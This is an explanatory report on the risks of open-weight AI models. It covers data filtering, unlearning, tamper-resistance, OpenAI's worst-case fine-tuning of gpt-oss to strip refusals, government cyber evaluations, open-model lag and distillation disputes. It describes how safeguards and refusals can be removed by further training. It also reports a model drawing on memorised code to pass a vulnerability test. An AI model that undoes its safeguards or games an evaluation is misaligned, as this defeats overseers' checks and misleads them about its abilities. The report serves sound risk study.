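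The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, nearly twice the score expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

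The researchers then tried to put the filtered-out knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models substantially resisted this, withstanding more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

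Ten thousand steps is a long run by the standards of this research, but it took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that such attempts may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would presumably take more expertise. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how good the text would have to be, so the strength of this barrier is uncertain.

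A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text, stopped them from doing so. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the abstract.

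How much this matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help to read it. But a model with a search tool can look for the passage itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows no virology may also search it badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no direct test of this in large models. The question has become more urgent as developers build models to use search tools by default.

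Filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has done much less to stop models from producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests, since neither takes specialist knowledge. In computer security, attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, and nobody has shown that a filter can separate them. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores.

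OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. A model trained on half of the material may still learn most of what it contains. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size. No one has publicly tested whether strict filtering works as well on a leading model.

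### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer that already has a finished model can try unlearning instead. It collects a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted ability and a "retain set" of abilities to keep. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model to reduce

L(w) = L_retain(w) − L_forget(w)

where w stands for the weights and each L on the right is the model's average prediction error on that set. The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at the forget set. Another method, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal signals for hazardous text in a random direction. It lowered scores on the WMDP questions while largely preserving general ability, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes.

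Low scores of this kind can mislead, as an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers trained a network of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They trained an identical network on English alone to represent perfect unlearning. They then trained the bilingual network to match the output probabilities of the English-only one in both languages, until the difference almost vanished. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual network had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both networks on Korean text, the bilingual one recovered the language much faster than the other learned it.

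The likely reason is that many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and training finds one close to where it started. Much of what the network knew about Korean stays in the weights without affecting the outputs, and a little more training can recover it. Lee and colleagues supported this explanation with a third network, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only one. It had no knowledge of Korean to recover, and it learned the language about as slowly as the English-only network did.

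This suggested that the problem could be remedied by unlearning first and then distilling the resulting model into a new network. The student network learns to copy the teacher's behaviour without inheriting the capabilities the teacher could still relearn. This is consistent with the finding that hidden traits pass less easily between models with different starting weights. The students resisted relearning far better than models that had only been through unlearning, and some were almost as resistant as a network trained on perfectly filtered data.

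Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. In their method, called UNDO, the student starts from

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN

where w is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old network to discard. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher while the student recovers. A higher α makes the unlearning last better but means a longer recovery.

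At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. A developer that has already trained its model would need this computation on top of the original training run, although one that planned to distil the model anyway would need little extra.

The method did less well in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The model became harder to retrain, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. The clear gains so far come from very small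 networks and from skills that are easy to separate, such as Korean or multiplication.

Distillation also cannot repair poor unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, the model was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After unlearning with representation misdirection, accuracy on addition and subtraction was only 62%, compared with 80% for the best method, and distilling from the resulting model also gave weaker results.

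### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. During training, the developer simulates a tampering attempt and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. Roughly, the developer looks for weights w that keep L_retain(w), the loss on capabilities to be preserved, low and L_harm(w′), the loss on harmful tasks, high, where w′ is the weights after the simulated tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a well-known method of this kind, TAR, in 2024.

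Papers on such defences often reported that models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the most outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can use 16 or more examples, so this result is closer to the papers' claims than it looks. But O'Brien and colleagues, who reviewed many of the same tests, put the limit at dozens or hundreds of examples. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier testers had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated areas.

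Each of these methods prepares the model for a narrow range of tampering, but a real tamperer can choose anything outside that range. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which had been among the best available. Before any tampering, it suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as data filtering did, but it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology.

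It still helped when added to filtering, because it made the filtered models more resistant to some prompts and to manipulation of their internal signals. But with enough data and training, someone can undo any of these safeguards, so developers can at best make the work slow and expensive.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since none of these safeguards is secure, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They did not do the same for AI research, where they judged the model far from dangerous.

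In biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it problems from public and internal collections. They compared it with three open models and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
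| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

OpenAI's own figure for tacit knowledge is more reliable than the 1.2-point deficit given in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four further tests. The altered model did about as well on them as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

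The Gryphon test shows how much capability a model's refusals can hide. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the estimated expert score of 20%. It remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data specifically for that skill.

The extra training made little difference in computer security. The model may have improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a sequence of steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use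 of time and tools. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. The test contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

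Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, but gave no extra training to the other open models they compared it with. Those models could have become more dangerous too, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The result is therefore stronger evidence of low marginal risk than it appears to be.

The study is weaker evidence that the absolute risk is low. The researchers had limited data, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, although other studies have got better results from models by dividing the work among several agents. They also did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a dangerous project, and high scores on them would not prove that a novice could complete the whole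 project. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although it brought in outside reviewers.

### Open models released in 2026

Few other developers have tested their models this way. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, no developer was known to have reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release for any other leading open-weight model. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from governments, and much of it concerns computer security.

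The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its ability in computer security was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its safeguards were mixed, and CAISI (2026) found that they did not stop the model from helping to develop software exploits.

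The next month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network, although the network had a deliberate way in and no defenders, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even so, gpt-oss had completed no simulated network attacks without hints a year earlier, though it was tested on different networks.

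The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks. Refusals therefore did little to lower its scores, and removing them would not raise the scores much. Further training or better tools might, so the scores are a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

The Just Security opinion article *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* describes the safeguards of Chinese models as consistently weak. It mentions a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. Weak refusals matter for ordinary users, who run the model unmodified. They matter less when comparing what determined attackers can do with Chinese and American open models, because an attacker can remove even strong refusals for a few hundred dollars.

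Meta's releases show why developers should state whether a risk rating takes safeguards into account. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that Muse Spark probably reached Meta's "high risk" category in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection and offered the model through its Meta AI service. If it had published the weights, the rating before safeguards would have been the relevant one. In August 2026, Meta published the weights of a smaller model. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates that model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, which is reassuring only if the rating still holds without the model's refusals.

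### Judging weights by what they can be made to do

To judge the risk of releasing a model's weights, a regulator needs to know what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, adds search and other tools, supplies documents and trains it further in the field of concern. The regulator can learn little about that risk from how the model behaves as shipped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also calls for models to be tested after hostile fine-tuning and before release.

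Safeguards should count in a model's favour only to the extent that they survive tampering. A data filter lowers the risk if it forces a tamperer to assemble a costly body of specialist text, but refusal training that someone can remove for $500 barely lowers it.

Toh and Jain argue that testing a base model says little about the versions others make from it, and conclude that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable systems. This is a good objection to testing only the model as released. A worst-case test partly answers it by estimating how dangerous altered versions could become, without examining each one. If a well-funded attempt to make the model dangerous falls far short, the fact that others can alter it is, on its own, a weak reason to withhold the weights.

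Test results for open-weight models depend on what kind of attacker the testers assume. When Meta assessed its open model Code World Model, it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend for public weights, since one expert can alter a model and share it with everyone else. OpenAI's assumption that an attacker has a seven-figure budget is safer, but a small developer could not afford to test against it.

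*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers fail to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, someone with better data or methods may still succeed. They will have years to try, because the weights stay public while training methods and tools improve. A regulator therefore needs a margin between the worst result that testers could produce and the level it considers dangerous.

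## How fast open models catch up, and how much of that is distillation

In 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released three to eight months earlier, depending on the test. Defenders and governments have that long to prepare before a capability becomes permanently available to the public. US officials say that Chinese developers have kept the lag short mainly through unauthorised distillation. The evidence that those developers collected outputs from American models is much stronger than the evidence that the outputs account for their progress.

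### How to measure a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the simplest measure of an open model's lag, which is how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as high on the same test. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of hard tests in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. By June, however, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached a given score, so it doesn't show how far ahead they are now.

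A single comparison depends heavily on when companies release their models, so the research organisation Epoch AI averaged the lag over time. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that model. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

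The average lag depends on how Epoch defines "significantly". Epoch resampled its test results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had been available since 18 November 2025, so under the stricter rule K2.6 started at least five months behind. But Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the lenient rule it can count as level with newer models. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

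Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so measuring the gap by OpenAI's rate of progress would give twice the headline figure.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may come from hosting. People who run private tests often use third-party hosts for Chinese models to keep their questions secret, and a poor host can lower a model's score.

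### Why the lag differs by task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in computer security. It gave models 70 short tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill, with five attempts per task. It also had them attempt long attacks on simulated networks without help. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

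One of the two was GLM-5.2, which several groups tested. Their results show how much the lag varies for a single model.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | AISI |
| US government's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | CAISI |
| US government's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
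| Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 | AISI |

The other model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was five months behind on AISI's short tasks but about eight months behind on the wider range of tests that CAISI (2026) used.

AISI puts less trust in the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls in one, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacks a hacking skill or failed to sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in closed models' hacking ability that it saw in April 2026.

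Later estimates concern GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced on 14 August. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, put it about four months behind leading US systems in computer security, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). Part of the difference may come from the estimates' different end dates. A model four months behind in mid-August would be six months behind in mid-October if nobody had published a better one. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, which it tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

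Some tests show almost no lag. Anthropic reported that the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own restricted Mythos model. In November, the Israeli company A Security tested seven models in its own four-agent hacking system, on web applications it had built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also an open model, came first, finding 93% of the planted flaws per run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for second at 86%. But the system divided the work into 100 leads for the models to follow, so they did not have to plan a whole attack. The test also left out Anthropic's models.

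The security firm Irregular tested planning directly and found a wide gap between open and closed models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. Open models therefore seem closest to closed ones on short, well-defined tasks and furthest behind on long ones.

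Code memorized in training can also distort the comparison. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Sometimes the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer.

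### Mythos Preview and the window for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

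If an open model followed four to seven months after Anthropic's announcement, it would appear between 7 August and 7 November. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 earlier than that, on 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI found that the model completed the network in 1 of 10 attempts.

Whether Kimi K3 had caught up depends on the measure. It averaged 17 steps, five fewer than Mythos Preview and one more than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. By that measure, Kimi K3 was nearly six months behind. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether a model that succeeded three times is better than one that succeeded once. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten, so the test could have missed an earlier open model with a small chance of success.

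Unreliable models can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so money would hardly be an obstacle. However, The Last Ones has no defenders, while a real network might have some who notice the first failed attempt.

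The network also tests only part of what made Mythos Preview unusual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pools about fifteen security tests, most of them about writing exploits, and finds a major advance. Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading models at writing exploits and solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set of challenges, although it handled long attacks more reliably than GLM-5.2 (Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). GLM-5.3's 12% in Anthropic's test suggests that the gap in exploit writing had narrowed by September. Open models reached different parts of Mythos Preview's ability at different times, so defenders cannot plan around a single date.

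Organisations with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable open model. Everyone else can install security updates, tighten access controls and keep better logs, as AISI advises. These measures would stop many of the attacks that current models can carry out, because those models have mainly succeeded against weakly defended systems. The few months before open models catch up are enough to update a web server, but often not to replace old industrial equipment.

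A fix protects users only once they install it. Open-source projects often publish a fix's code before the update reaches users, and attackers can study that code to find the flaw. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, issued a call to action in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could reserve such capabilities for benign users.

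### The accusations of distillation

Anthropic has made the most detailed public accusations among the companies. By July 2026 it had published several blog posts and written to members of Congress. In September it reported almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were part of distillation campaigns, according to a Reuters report carried in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

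These companies can see who queries their models, so they are well placed to detect someone collecting outputs for training. The volume of exchanges is large enough to matter, since the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned from only about 800,000 samples. But some of the exchanges may not have been collected for training, because Chinese programmers also use Claude to write software, and heavy ordinary use can look like distillation to the provider.

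In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls (The Decoder). If both allegations are true, distillation and the chips could each explain some of K3's performance, but the allegations don't establish how much each contributed.

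The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest set of claims on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They repeated the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 and added that it had used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

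Some details of the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. The newer teachers could have contributed to later versions, such as V3.2 in December 2025, but not to the originals. The agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. These problems make the list an unreliable record of how particular models were trained, but they do not refute the central accusation.

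Some of the best evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

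The researchers wrote these accounts themselves, so the accounts show both that people collected the outputs and that people trained models on them. But most of the projects Reuters describes involved small or specialised models, and they provide little evidence of how companies built their flagship models. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to use American models.

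### Moonshot's denial and the sceptics

Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation had produced its performance. Anyone with the weights can inspect the architecture, but they can't tell from it how much those changes contributed. The reported denial does not cover whether Moonshot collected Claude's outputs. Both sides could be partly right, because a developer can design a more efficient model and also train it on a competitor's answers.

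The timing suggests that Fable 5 played a limited role in Kimi K3's training. Fable 5 was available by 17 June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. If Moonshot first got access in June, it had time to fine-tune on Fable 5's answers but probably not to train a 2.8-trillion-weight base model on them. Moonshot could have trained on answers from older Claude models earlier.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, is sceptical of Anthropic's campaign. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he complains that the company has shared "minimal technical evidence" while pressing for policies that would protect it from competitors. He accepts that Anthropic detected foreign companies using its service, but describes them as paying customers. He also argues that if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as it claims, it should be able to secure access to them or should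 not offer them through an API.

Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not make the accusation false. Two months after Lambert wrote, the three government agencies published claims supporting Anthropic's account, but they did not supply the measurement he had asked for. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list teacher models and skills but do not estimate how well the student models would have done without distillation.

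A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave Reuters a figure that outsiders could check.

### From collected outputs to better models

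The direct way to measure how much distillation helped would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with the American models' outputs and one without, and compare them. Only the developers have the data and intermediate models to do this, and an accused company has little reason to publish the result. Server logs can show that someone collected answers. Traces of Claude's style in a finished model would suggest that it was trained on some of those answers, though it might have picked up the style from web pages. Neither kind of evidence would show how much the answers improved the model.

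The Decoder argues that a model distilled from Claude should be good at general tasks but weak at hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, but it would also fit if Moonshot had simply put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, even though its developer, Z.AI, is among the companies accused of distilling Claude. CAISI put it four months behind in computer security and six months behind overall. Two months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in Anthropic's exploit test, so the blocking evidently did not stop Z.AI from improving its models' hacking ability.

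GLM-5.3 also shows how much a developer can gain without a new base model. Z.AI says it kept GLM-5.2's base and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training, is the stage where a competitor's outputs are most useful. The rapid improvement could therefore owe much to distillation, but it could also come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which needs no teacher model.

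The results from the models distilled from R1 suggested that distillation mainly helps a model use what its base already contains, so it can't have given Moonshot or Z.AI their base models. It could plausibly have saved them months of post-training. The public evidence supports the view that distillation made a real contribution, but it isn't enough to estimate a percentage or to establish the US government's claim that distillation was the main cause.

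### The delays of November 2026

If open models rely heavily on distillation, they should fall further behind when American companies make it harder. Reuters reported the first signs of this in November 2026. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, and a person familiar with the matter said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's outputs became harder to get, Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

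Moonshot's reported switch suggests that its developers find such outputs valuable enough to seek replacements. It also makes the delays a less decisive test, because the company still had teacher models. GLM-5.5 is also far larger than its predecessors, with about 3 trillion weights compared with 750 billion for the model behind GLM-5.4, so training it would have been slow and difficult even with unlimited access to Claude.

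Tighter US chip rules make the effect harder to isolate. Since 19 November, data centre operators outside the US have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The rule came too late to explain much of Z.AI's missed November date, unless the company or its suppliers had changed their plans in advance. It accounts for more of the later delays. Reuters' sources said it could push GLM-5.5 into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's major releases from the usual six months to a year or more.

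Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation hurt post-training and so delay intermediate releases first, while limits on computing power hurt the initial training of new flagships. Z.AI nevertheless released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in late November. If Chan is right, that release suggests the safeguards against distillation had not yet done serious damage, although nobody outside Z.AI knows whether the model would have come sooner or been better without them.

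Comparing Chinese developers may eventually help show whether a slowdown comes from a shortage of computing power or from losing access to the outputs of American models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind much faster than the others in 2027, a shortage of computing power would be the more likely cause. If all four slow down by a similar amount, the loss of American outputs would be more likely, provided that Huawei's chips prove good enough for training.

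## Stopping unauthorised distillation

Developers have to get a closed model's outputs through its owner's service, so the owner is the first party able to prevent unauthorised distillation. The owner can check who its customers are, limit how much output each one receives, look for traffic that resembles data collection and alter the model's responses. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its new measures had cut the data distillers took from Claude by about 90% to 99%. American law has contributed much less. Private lawsuits are poorly suited to stopping distillation, and Congress had not passed the main bill against it by early December 2026.

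### Customer checks and limits on use

Providers refuse to sell access in some countries and may ask new customers for a phone number, a payment card or company documents. Distillers have responded with networks of fraudulent accounts, and stricter identity checks make each account more expensive. The checks also delay honest customers, require them to share personal data, and shut out people in unsupported countries regardless of what they want the model for.

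A cap on each account's use works only if the provider can tell which accounts the same customer controls. If a provider allowed each account a million tokens a day, one account would need almost 12 years to collect the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs, but a thousand accounts would need less than five days.

In February 2026 Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and said they involved hundreds of fraudulent accounts, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. If there were 500 accounts, each would have averaged about 6,800 exchanges. A busy team of programmers could reach the same number, so a usage cap low enough to stop such an account would also stop the team.

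### Detecting unusual traffic

Providers look for signs of unauthorised distillation in patterns across accounts. A group of accounts may be collecting training data if they send similar prompts at similar times or ask almost entirely for difficult reasoning. But a university testing a model on thousands of problems produces similar traffic.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In such designs, a first stage that uses little compute usually screens all requests, and a more careful second stage examines the suspicious ones. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the company counts by request, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests.

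The table assumes that the classifier blocks 99% of distillers' requests and 0.1% of all others. Even with such a low false-positive rate, the share of blocked requests that come from distillers depends on how common distillation is.

| Distillers' share of requests | Distillers' requests blocked, per million | Legitimate requests blocked, per million | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
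| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |

Anthropic may be nearer the top of the table, since it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks and given up significant revenue by doing so. If a provider had few distillers among its users, most of those it blocked would be legitimate customers.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It caps persistent abusers' usage and charges them even for the queries it blocks.

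### Withholding the reasoning

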